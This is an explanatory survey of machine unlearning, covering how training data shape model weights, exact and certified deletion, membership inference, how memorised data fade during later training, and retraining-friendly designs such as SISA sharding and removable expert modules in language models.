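# Removing old training data from machine-learned models, and what deletion does to their behaviour

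## What a trained model keeps from its data, and what deletion would mean

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove training data from a model that has already learned from them. The data are stored as records, each holding one example, such as a labelled photograph, a patient's file or a page of text. The model is a separate, long list of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted while it read the records, so erasing a record does not change the weights. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which gave the field its name, describes a lab member who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched Google for the television show "Jeopardy!", and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search from his history.

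People ask for deletion for different reasons. Participants in the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, may withdraw at any time. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, reproduce the email that told one of them to stop using certain participants' data. In some places the law supports such requests. Publishers may want copyrighted work removed from a model. An operator may discover that some of the data were wrong or planted by an attacker. Developers may also want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sorts these motives into access revocation, where somebody takes data back, and model correction, where the developer wants better behaviour. Liu argues that correction can be useful without formal guarantees.

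### How examples become weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The program feeds the model an example and compares the output with the right answer, which for a language model is simply the next piece of the text. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into a single number, higher for worse answers. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

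new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss at the old weights

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a minibatch, a small random selection of examples, and the program may go through the whole dataset many times. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. Each minibatch held 1,024 sequences of roughly 2,000 tokens, and one run took 143,000 steps.

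Each training step changes many weights at once, and all the examples influence the same weights. After training, no weight corresponds to any single example.

When an input passes through the finished network, each layer produces a pattern of activations, and these patterns are the model's representation of the input. They carry information that no one labelled. van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a word's part of speech or a text's topic from the representations alone. The probes began to improve at around training step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. So the model may be able to reproduce a training example, and the example has also helped to shape representations that the model uses for everything else.

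### Three acts called deletion

"Deletion" can mean three things. Erasing the record removes a training example from storage, so no future training run can use it. Removing its influence means changing the weights so that they no longer depend on the example. Suppression stops the model from revealing some knowledge, perhaps with an output filter, while the weights still hold it.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that removing data and suppressing outputs are easily confused, and that doing one does not guarantee the other. Filtering a model's outputs leaves its weights unchanged. A model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because such models generalise beyond their training examples. This matters most for dangerous knowledge. A developer who removes one paper on designing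 viruses removes that paper's influence, but cannot be sure that the model is unable to piece the method together from other sources.

Unlearning, in the strict sense, is any procedure that changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data. The chosen data are called the forget set, and the remaining training data are called the retain set.

### A mean and a network

Removal is easy for some models. A simple example is the mean of 4, 7, 9 and 12, which have a sum of 32 and a mean of 8. If the owner of the 12 withdraws it, we can subtract 12 from the sum and divide the remaining 20 by three, which gives about 6.67. This is the same mean we would have computed if the 12 had never been included, and we need only the stored sum and count to get it.

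Quite a few useful learning algorithms work this way. Cao and Yang showed that a naive Bayes classifier, which sorts items by how often their features appear under each label, depends on its training data only through a set of counts. Unlearning an example means lowering the counts it contributed to. In their re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, unlearning an example took just under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

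Now suppose a model is trained on the same four numbers by gradient steps. The model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its loss on a number x is ½(w − x)². With a learning rate of ½, each step moves w halfway towards the current number. The 4 takes w to 2, the 7 to 4.5, the 9 to 6.75 and the 12 to 9.375. If the owner of the 4 withdraws it, retraining without it takes w to 3.5, then 6.25, then 9.125, so the right correction is to subtract 0.25. Subtracting the 2 that the first step added would give 7.375, which is too low because the first step also changed the weight from which each later step started, and so changed the size of those steps.

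In this toy case one can still work out the correction, because each later step halves the difference whatever the weight is. There is no such rule for a neural network, because its gradients depend on the current weights in a complicated way. Removing an early example changes the next gradient, which changes the weights used to compute the one after that, and so on to the end of training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, count this among the main reasons unlearning is hard.

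Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how far two training runs drift apart after a small change. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed one copy slightly, and then trained both on identical data in identical order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to clearly different solutions: networks on the straight line between their weights had a higher loss than either copy. One kind of disturbance imitated an extra step on a random minibatch, which is similar to adding or removing a few examples. But the sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones. It is safer to conclude that nobody can tell in advance which examples steer the outcome than that every example does.

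### The retrained model as yardstick

Even without a way to subtract an example from a model, we can define the ideal result as the model that training from scratch on the retain set alone would have produced. Cao and Yang used this retrained model as their standard. They called unlearning complete if the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction for every possible input, and in practice they measured how often the two agree on a test set. Agreement doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a mistake that both systems make counts as agreement.

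There is no single retrained model, because the training program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the data. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and changing it produces a different model from the same data. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten models at each of five sizes, changing only the seed. Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either source of randomness is enough to change the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied about as much from run to run when only the starting weights changed as when only the data order did.

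How large the differences look depends on the measurement, and an average over many tasks can hide large ones. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tasks, but the same baseline's scores on one grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed.

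Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained model therefore proves little, because the two could answer many questions differently even if retraining with another seed would have produced the unlearned model. Cao and Yang recognised this and accepted an unlearned system that is consistent with any one of the possible retrained systems. This standard is a little too lenient, because a procedure could search all the possible retrained models and always return the one most like the original. Each result would pass, but the choice would depend on the deleted data and could reveal them.

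Ginart and colleagues and Bourtoule and colleagues closed this gap, both in 2019, by comparing the whole spread of outcomes. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the full training data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), D, F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F).

Under this definition, if we train a model and unlearn the data many times with fresh seeds, and separately retrain many times on the retain set, every possible kind of model appears equally often in both groups. This is still the standard definition, and *Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives it in almost the same form. Retraining from scratch satisfies it trivially but takes the full compute of a new training run.

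### Coming close

Approximate unlearning aims only to come near that distribution. Getting the weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough, as *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) shows with a small linear model. Each training example affects a separate weight, which stays at zero unless that example was in the data. If a procedure shrinks the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at that weight can still tell that the example was there.

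Guo and colleagues instead limit how well anybody could tell the two kinds of model apart. For every set T of possible models, their definition requires

P[U(A(D), D, F) is in T] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without F) is in T] + δ

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. (They state it for one deleted example at a time.) It helps to think of T as all the models that some investigator's test would flag as having used the deleted data. Take ε = 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105. If the test wrongly flags 5% of retrained models, it can flag at most about 5.5% of unlearned ones, plus δ. Such a test is nearly useless, and the inequality covers every test, including those that nobody has invented yet. The δ is an allowance for rare failures of the bound, and the promise is worth much only if it is tiny. With both numbers at zero, unlearning is exact.

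Approximate unlearning with a proved bound of this kind is called certified unlearning. Guo and colleagues state the bound for the model itself, while Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, state it for the model's prediction on any single input. The version for predictions is weaker, since somebody who holds the weights can examine much more than one prediction.

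Differential privacy applies the same inequality to training itself, for any two datasets that differ in one example, so a model trained that way already meets the definition of Guo and colleagues. Bourtoule and colleagues do not count this as forgetting, because each example still contributes a little to the model, which could not learn if none did.

### Memorisation and membership inference

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training text as memorised if the model gives that particular text an unusually high probability. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce the text in response to a prompt. A capable model can guess a predictable phrase, so reproduction alone does not show memorisation. The language model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages it had never seen about 24% as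 often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. A more troublesome error for deletion is to conclude that a model has not memorised a text because it never reproduces it. For Llama 3.1 70B and a set of books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence of memorisation, though a passage that improbable would not appear in any practical amount of sampling.

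Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. A low loss on the example is a hint, but some examples are easy for any model. Stronger tests therefore involve training reference models, some with the example and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. The models trained without it serve the same purpose as the retrained models above. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to find out how well this works on language models. They scored the test by how often it ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. After one pass through a dataset of the usual size, the score stayed below 0.7. Repetition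 raised the score for one small model from 0.62 to 0.74 when it was trained on half the data twice instead of all the data once. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a deletion that passes one of these checks may well fail the other.

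## How data added later overwrite what was learned earlier

Training on new data keeps changing a model's weights, so the influence of old data fades to some extent even if nobody removes it. How far it fades depends a lot on what one measures and on how often and when the data appeared. If the influence faded quickly and completely, a developer could answer a deletion request by erasing the record and continuing to train as usual.

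### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses its ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and papers on it go back to at least 1989. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a language model that learned six batches of facts one after another. By the end, it kept only 19.3% of its recall of the first batch. When half of the training text for each new batch came from earlier batches, it kept 84.8%.

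Mixing in old data like this is called replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that it greatly reduces forgetting of what a model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad text. If the original data are unavailable, text the model generates works equally well. Developers have good reason to use replay to preserve a model's old skills, but it probably also slows the forgetting of old data that somebody might want removed.

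Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, looked for the same effect within a single task. They counted a forgetting event each time a network misclassified a training image it had previously classified correctly. They checked an image only when it came up in a minibatch, so they probably missed some events. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was 31.3%. The networks forgot unusual pictures most often. When Toneva and colleagues gave a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, the network forgot, at least once, every mislabelled image it had learned.

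The network was shown these images repeatedly, so it could relearn them. A wrong answer on an example also doesn't show that the example has left no trace in the network. For deletion, it is more useful to measure whether anyone can still tell that the example was in the training data.

### How long one example stays detectable

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting by how often an attack succeeds. A training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps after the last training step on it, the attack A succeeds at a rate of at most α. If A is a membership inference test and α is 50%, then after k steps the test does no better than guessing. This is a much weaker requirement than exact unlearning, which defeats every possible test, because only the chosen attack has to fail.

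To measure forgetting, Jagielski and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with some extra examples and one without. They then continued training both on the ordinary data while repeatedly running the attack. They added the extra examples in two ways. INJECT trains on them at one chosen step in the middle of training, which suits very large datasets that training passes through only once or a few times. POISON mixes them into the data from the start and removes them at a chosen step. This imitates fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on different, usually narrower data.

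In an experiment on the ImageNet collection of photographs, researchers injected a minibatch ten times at epoch 50 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the dataset), then used an attack to guess which images had been injected. The attack's precision, meaning the share of its positive guesses that were right, stayed very high for many epochs and took ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%, where guessing at random would give 50%. The attack had a false-alarm rate of 10%, so at 65% precision it still caught nearly 19% of the injected images. Forgetting looked faster when measured by ordinary accuracy, which on images repeated ten times had levelled off after 20,000 steps, when the attack's precision was still about 70%.

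For speech and text they used canaries, which are made-up secrets that a researcher plants in the training data. They ranked each planted secret by its loss among all the secrets they could have planted instead, and computed its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

Suppose there are 2²⁰ candidates, a little over a million. If the planted secret has the lowest loss, its rank is 1 and its exposure is 20. If it ranks 1,024th, its exposure is 10, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A secret in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, so a secret the model never saw should have an exposure near 1. Each one-point drop in exposure doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

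On LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English, the canaries were random words read by a speech synthesiser, with 20 copies of each. When Jagielski and colleagues removed them from the training data after 50,000 steps, their average exposure was 14.0. Within 10,000 more steps it fell to 5.6, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 it was roughly 2, still slightly above the level for canaries the model had not been trained on. In a language model with 110 million parameters (weights), exposure returned to the guessing level within 10,000 steps, but it had only reached about 2 to begin with.

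Repetition and difficulty mattered most. The attack was less precise 200 steps after injection on images the model had trained on once than 20,000 steps after injection on images it had trained on ten times. Hard examples also stayed detectable for longer. This is compatible with Toneva and colleagues' finding that networks forget unusual images most, because they measured whether a network still labelled an image correctly, whereas the attack detects whether the image was in the training data. A network can usually label a typical picture without training on it, so training on it leaves little for an attack to detect. Learning an unusual picture requires a noticeable change to the network, and some of that change can remain after the network starts mislabelling the picture again.

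### Why random order helps

In the one-weight model of the previous section, the first number's effect on the weight halves with every later step but never reaches zero. Anyone who knows the other numbers and their order can compute the final weight with and without the first number and see which result matches the actual weight.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that this holds for any model that estimates a mean by such steps in a fixed order. They also tested it on a simple classifier of clothing pictures. An attacker who knew all the other data and the exact order of the minibatches could simulate the training with and without a given example. After 95 epochs, this attacker could still tell with 97% accuracy whether an example had been used in epoch 5.

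Now suppose the later numbers come at random and the attacker does not know them. The final weight then varies from run to run, and a small difference gets lost in the variation. Jagielski and colleagues prove a version of this for two runs that start with opposite examples, v and −v, and then take k steps on random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. They measure how far apart the two spreads of final models are by a quantity called the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order a, and show that it is at most

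(2a / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here Σ describes how the ordinary data vary, and vᵀΣ⁻¹v is larger the more unusual v is. Doubling the number of later steps halves the bound, and an unusual example needs more steps to reach the same bound. The protection comes from what the attacker doesn't know, so a developer who has kept the seed and the data order could, at least in principle, run the simulation.

Randomness is not always enough to make a model forget early data. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with k-means, a method that sorts data into k groups, each around a centre. They used it to find two groups, starting with ten points near −1 and ten near 1. In half of the comparison they added a single outlier at −0.01. Later data contained a third cluster, around 0.03. Without the outlier, the centres sit at about −1 and 1, and the new cluster is slightly closer to the right-hand centre. With the outlier,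 the left-hand centre moves to about −0.91 and becomes the closer one, so the new cluster joins the left-hand group and pulls its centre further right. Adding more data does not reverse this. An attacker who saw only the final grouping could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been included.

This is a contrived case, and the same study found nothing similar in its attacks on neural networks. But Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes early in training can lead a network to a different solution, so some early examples might leave a lasting effect that current attacks cannot detect.

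### Repetition and position in pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built pairs of language models to study memorisation in realistic pretraining. In each pair, the standard model trained on English web text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text plus book passages, invented biographies, test questions and similar material. They chose at random whether each of these additional texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

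The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less from the same number of copies on nearly every task. Memorisation therefore depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Wei and colleagues also ran four standard membership tests on the largest perturbed model. The table gives the best score of the four, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

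| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Six further models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, received the added texts during only one half or one quarter of pretraining. When the texts came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they came in the last quarter, more of the text could be extracted than from the model that had received it throughout. Spacing may explain some of this increase, since copies confined to a quarter of the run are presumably closer together.

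"No memorisation" here means none that these tests could find, and Wei and colleagues describe their tests as giving lower bounds on memorisation. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair by coin flip to replace some of the original training text. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had never seen the documents but was trained with the same seed and otherwise identical data.

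On average, one exposure made each token of a document about 2% more likely, compared with the document's partner. In the final model, this effect hardly depended on when the exposure had happened. Banaei and colleagues found that the model had nevertheless been forgetting, by going through its checkpoints, copies saved every 1,000 updates during training. Documents from before update 4,000 had raised the log-probability per token by 0.0843 at first, and 21% of this was left at the end. Documents from after update 20,000 had raised it by only 0.0217, but 82% was left. In both cases, the remaining increase was about 0.018. The learning rate falls steadily to zero over this stage, so early documents make a bigger change and then lose more of it. With another schedule the two effects would not cancel, which may be partly why position mattered so much more in the Hubble models.

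Over all insertion times, the trace kept 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These shares are upper bounds, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 495 updates late on average and missed the true peak. An update covers roughly 2 million tokens, so the trace fell below half its peak after some 10 billion tokens. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, found faster fading in a model with 100 million parameters and a constant learning rate. Its advantage on text it had seen decayed substantially between 1 and 5 billion tokens later. The decay curve looked the same at 20 billion tokens of training as at 500 billion, so fading did not slow as training continued.

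Repetition counteracts this overwriting. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into the training data up to 32 times, and the trace a paper left in the model grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At 32 copies, each token was about twice as likely as it would otherwise have been.

### Outputs fade before representations

Much of the evidence above comes from models' outputs, but Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also examined representations in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the other half. But for orders of magnitude more steps, when a dropped expansion appeared in the input, they still represented it as equivalent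 to the ones they kept.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η. New data push the outputs in a consistent direction, so after t steps the weights have moved a distance proportional to η × t. Once the outputs have adapted, the remaining updates are mostly noise from the random choice of minibatches. These noisy steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only in proportion to η × √t. A learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes the first change take ten times as long and the second a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues' measurements at three learning rates fit both predictions.

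The test was repeated with a model that had learned English and French and then continued training on English alone. Well before the hundredth step, it had stopped writing French. If French text was added back early enough, the model recovered at once. Relearning became much harder only later, when the representations had begun to degrade. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that old facts became unreachable and then returned later in the same fine-tuning, but not when the new facts were about real entities. A model that has stopped producing something may therefore need only a few more training steps to produce it again.

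### Fading as a substitute for deletion

Traces of old data fade only with further training, so whatever a model learned last has had no time to fade when the developer releases it. The later stages that turn a language model into an assistant also cause little fading. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the official recipe for OLMo 2, and 89% of the average trace survived. Even a long continuation of pretraining can leave much in place. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied a model that had trained for another 30 billion tokens, two thirds of them new Danish text and one third from its original corpus. The extra training only modestly reduced the model's long verbatim copying from the original corpus.

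The averages also hide large differences between texts. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that every later training step on other data weakens the memorisation of a sequence. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found this pattern in the Pythia family of language models for sequences that had appeared more than five times in training. These sequences seem to have stayed memorised because they kept recurring. But the models had also memorised some sequences that appeared five times or fewer, and on average the updates from other data did not weaken these. A person asking for deletion would worry about just this kind of rare text. It is hard to say how common such cases are, because Eichin and colleagues examined only 32 sequences of each kind and simulated the updates instead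 of replaying the real ones.

The chance of detection varies in the same way. Using the institute's run for comparison and a false-alarm rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. When they set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they caught 52% of short posts from the question site StackExchange and under 6% of scientific papers. A group is easier to detect than any one of its members, so a publisher's thousand articles may still be detectable together after the trace of each one has faded. Thirteen documents, each matched with one the model had not seen, were enough to show in four cases out of five that the model had trained on the set.

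A person asking for deletion usually can't know how many copies of their details were in the training data. Personal details tend to appear on several pages in different words, so removing exact duplicates will not remove them all. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still recover the personal details. For biographies that appeared often, an attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies.

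Fading helps developers plan training more than it helps them answer deletion requests. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training and diluting them in a larger corpus, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest concentrating other protections on the examples that come last. Both seem sensible ways to lower the average risk. When a particular person asks for deletion, though, the developer can report only that known attacks rarely succeed on similar texts that were used once, about as long before training ended. An unusual text may be an exception, and a better attack could succeed on the others too.

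## Removing data by retraining, and designs that make retraining cheap

A developer who can't rely on fading can retrain from scratch, but every deletion request then requires a full training run. Researchers have designed models that confine each example's influence to a small part of the training, so deleting an example requires repeating only that part.

### Models built from sums

The mean and the naive Bayes classifier both depend on their data only through a few stored totals. Cao and Yang turned this into a general recipe. Write each total as

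G = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)

where each x is a training example with its label and g is a function chosen before training starts. For naive Bayes, g might be 1 if a program is malicious and contains a certain feature, and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm computes its model from a fixed number of such totals, we can unlearn an example by subtracting its g from each total and computing the model again. The result is identical to retraining, and the cost doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Linear regression also has this form.

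The correction has to cover every stage of the system. The malware detector Zozzle scores possible features with a statistical test and keeps only the most useful. Deleting an example can change which features are kept, so Cao and Yang first corrected the scores, then added or dropped features, and then updated the classifier.

Many algorithms, including gradient descent, instead work in rounds, with each round's totals depending on the result of the round before. For these, Cao and Yang subtract the deleted example from the last round's totals and resume training from there. PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files, needed 2.4 rounds on average this way, against 42 for retraining, though with only 65 files to train on, this saved no measurable time. If the algorithm can converge to only one answer, resuming gives the same model as retraining. A neural network can converge to many, and because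 the resumed run starts from weights that the deleted example helped to set, it may tend towards different answers from a fresh start. Resuming is then not exact deletion, though it can still satisfy Cao and Yang's own, looser standard.

### Clustering by rounding or splitting

Ginart and colleagues achieved exact deletion for k-means. The standard k-means algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.

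Their first version rounds the centres to a grid in every iteration. Suppose a cluster holds 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Deleting one moves the mean by at most about 0.0001. If the grid points are 0.01 apart and the grid has a random offset, the rounded centre changes in at most about 1% of cases. The program stores what it computed in each iteration and uses it to check whether the deletion would have changed any rounded centre. If not, the model is already what retraining would have produced, and only the stored figures need updating. If a centre would have changed, or if the deleted point was one of the random starting centres, the program retrains from scratch.

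The other version randomly splits the data into groups, clusters each group separately, and then clusters the resulting centres. To delete a point, it repeats the clustering for that point's group and then for the centres.

Ginart and colleagues ran 1,000 deletions on each of six datasets. Rounding was between 2.2 and 584 times as fast as retraining after every deletion, and splitting was between 13 and 71 times as fast. Rounding had its smallest speedup on the MNIST digits, where each picture has 784 numbers and a change in any of them can force a full retraining. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the loss, which measures how poorly the clusters fit the data, was within 4% of that of ordinary k-means, but in the worst case it was 44% higher.

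### SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues applied the idea of splitting to neural networks. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into S shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Divide each shard into R slices.
3. For each shard, train a separate network. Start with slice 1 and save a checkpoint, continue on slices 1 and 2 together and save another, and so on until the network has trained on the whole shard.
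4. To classify a new input, run all S networks and return the label with the most votes.

The networks exchange no information during training, so only the network trained on the deleted example's shard has to change. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the example's shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice was added, and repeats the rest of that network's training without the example. If the example was in slice 1, the network starts again from random weights. The developer must also replace the network's later checkpoints, since they carry the example's influence too.

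With 20 shards, a single deletion request needs about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. Slicing helps less, saving on average at most a third of the remaining work. Training is slowest near the end, when the network is working through nearly the whole shard, and most deletions require repeating that part. The developer also has to store a checkpoint for each slice, which means 1,000 checkpoints for 20 shards of 50 slices each.

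SISA is exact because, after a deletion, every network has the same distribution as if its shard had never held the example. This makes the result equivalent to a retrained collection of 20 networks, which may be less accurate than one network trained on all the data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee holds only if people do not choose their deletion requests in response to the model's earlier outputs.

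How much accuracy SISA loses depends on the task. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each and compared SISA with retraining one network on everything after each batch of requests. SISA was 4.63 times as fast for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on both datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the right label was among its top five predictions 19.45 percentage points less often, because each network had too few examples of each kind of object to learn from. Averaging the networks' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered about four percentage points.

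Starting from a network already trained on other data helped much more. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, using ten shards. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points, or by less than one when an answer counted as correct if any of the network's five best guesses was right. But every network in the collection then starts from the same ImageNet weights, and SISA cannot remove the influence of an ImageNet photograph from those weights.

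### The cost of many requests

Suppose K deletion requests arrive together and each affects one of 20 shards, chosen uniformly at random. A given shard is unaffected by one request with probability 0.95 and by all K with probability 0.95ᴷ, so the requests affect 20(1 − 0.95ᴷ) shards on average. The table ignores slicing and counts retraining all 20 shards as one full run.

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Speed-up over a full run |
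|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 1.05 |

This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the gains disappear above about three requests per shard. A developer who handles each request immediately still uses a twentieth of the compute needed to retrain fully each time, but twenty requests then take as much compute as one full run. Handling all twenty in one batch takes about two thirds of a run.

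The same arithmetic applies to one person with twenty records scattered at random. Keeping each person's records in one shard would be better. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest also grouping people who are likely to ask for deletion, so that most requests fall in a few small shards. They warn that this could make predictions less fair, because members of some groups may have more reason to withdraw their data.

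Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves less data per network and more networks to maintain. The survey *SoK* (2026) concludes that later refinements have not removed this trade-off. Repeated large deletions also degrade the system. In *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection Using Multi-Shard SISA* (2026), a detector stayed accurate through mild deletions spread over several shards, but got much worse after ten rounds that each deleted 10% of the data, especially when there were many shards.

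### Removable modules in language models

Splitting a language model's training data into 20 shards and training a separate model on each would leave each model short of data. It is more practical to train one shared model on data that probably won't need deleting, and separate modules on the rest. A module can be an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained while the shared model stays fixed) or a larger part of the network.

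Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used larger parts in *FlexOlmo*, a mixture of experts. Some layers in this design contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the public model's expert blocks and trains the copy next to the originals on 50 billion tokens of their own data. The original blocks and all the shared layers stay frozen, so the new expert learns to work with the public model and, through it, with experts that other owners train elsewhere.

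For each expert i, the router has a vector rᵢ, learned only from that owner's data. When a token with internal activations x arrives, the router computes the score rᵢ · x for every expert, picks the experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

output = sum over the chosen experts of softmax(rᵢ · x) × Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ is expert i, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes Mᵢ and rᵢ. Nothing else was trained on those data, so no retraining is needed.

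Shi and colleagues tested this with a public expert and seven others, for subjects such as news, code and mathematics. The full model averaged 52.4 over ten groups of tasks, against 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. The design loses some quality compared with joint training. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data, with twice the compute, averaged 51.5.

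The guarantee covers only whole datasets. If a journalist asks the developer to remove one article, the developer has to drop all the news data or retrain the news expert. The guarantee also doesn't cover the public model, and the separation between public and private data is imperfect. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news from the public web text, but any article it missed went into the weights that every expert shares.

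After merging, the developer can also tune all the router vectors together on public documents that resemble the owners' private data. The full model scores 52.4 with this tuning and 51.3 without it. The tuning weakens the guarantee a little further, because an expert that takes part can affect the other experts' vectors, and a classifier trained on the private data helps choose the documents. A developer who wants strict deletion would need to skip the tuning or redo it without the departing owner.

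Some later designs give up more of this separation. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the approach to the later training stages that teach a model to follow instructions and use tools, where freezing all the shared layers did not work. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the layers that read and write tokens frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training, and 46.4 with them unfrozen. The method then averages the changed shared layers across all experts, so removing an expert leaves some of its contribution in the average. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) has the same problem, and recommends keeping the full average after a removal only if perfect unlearning isn't needed.

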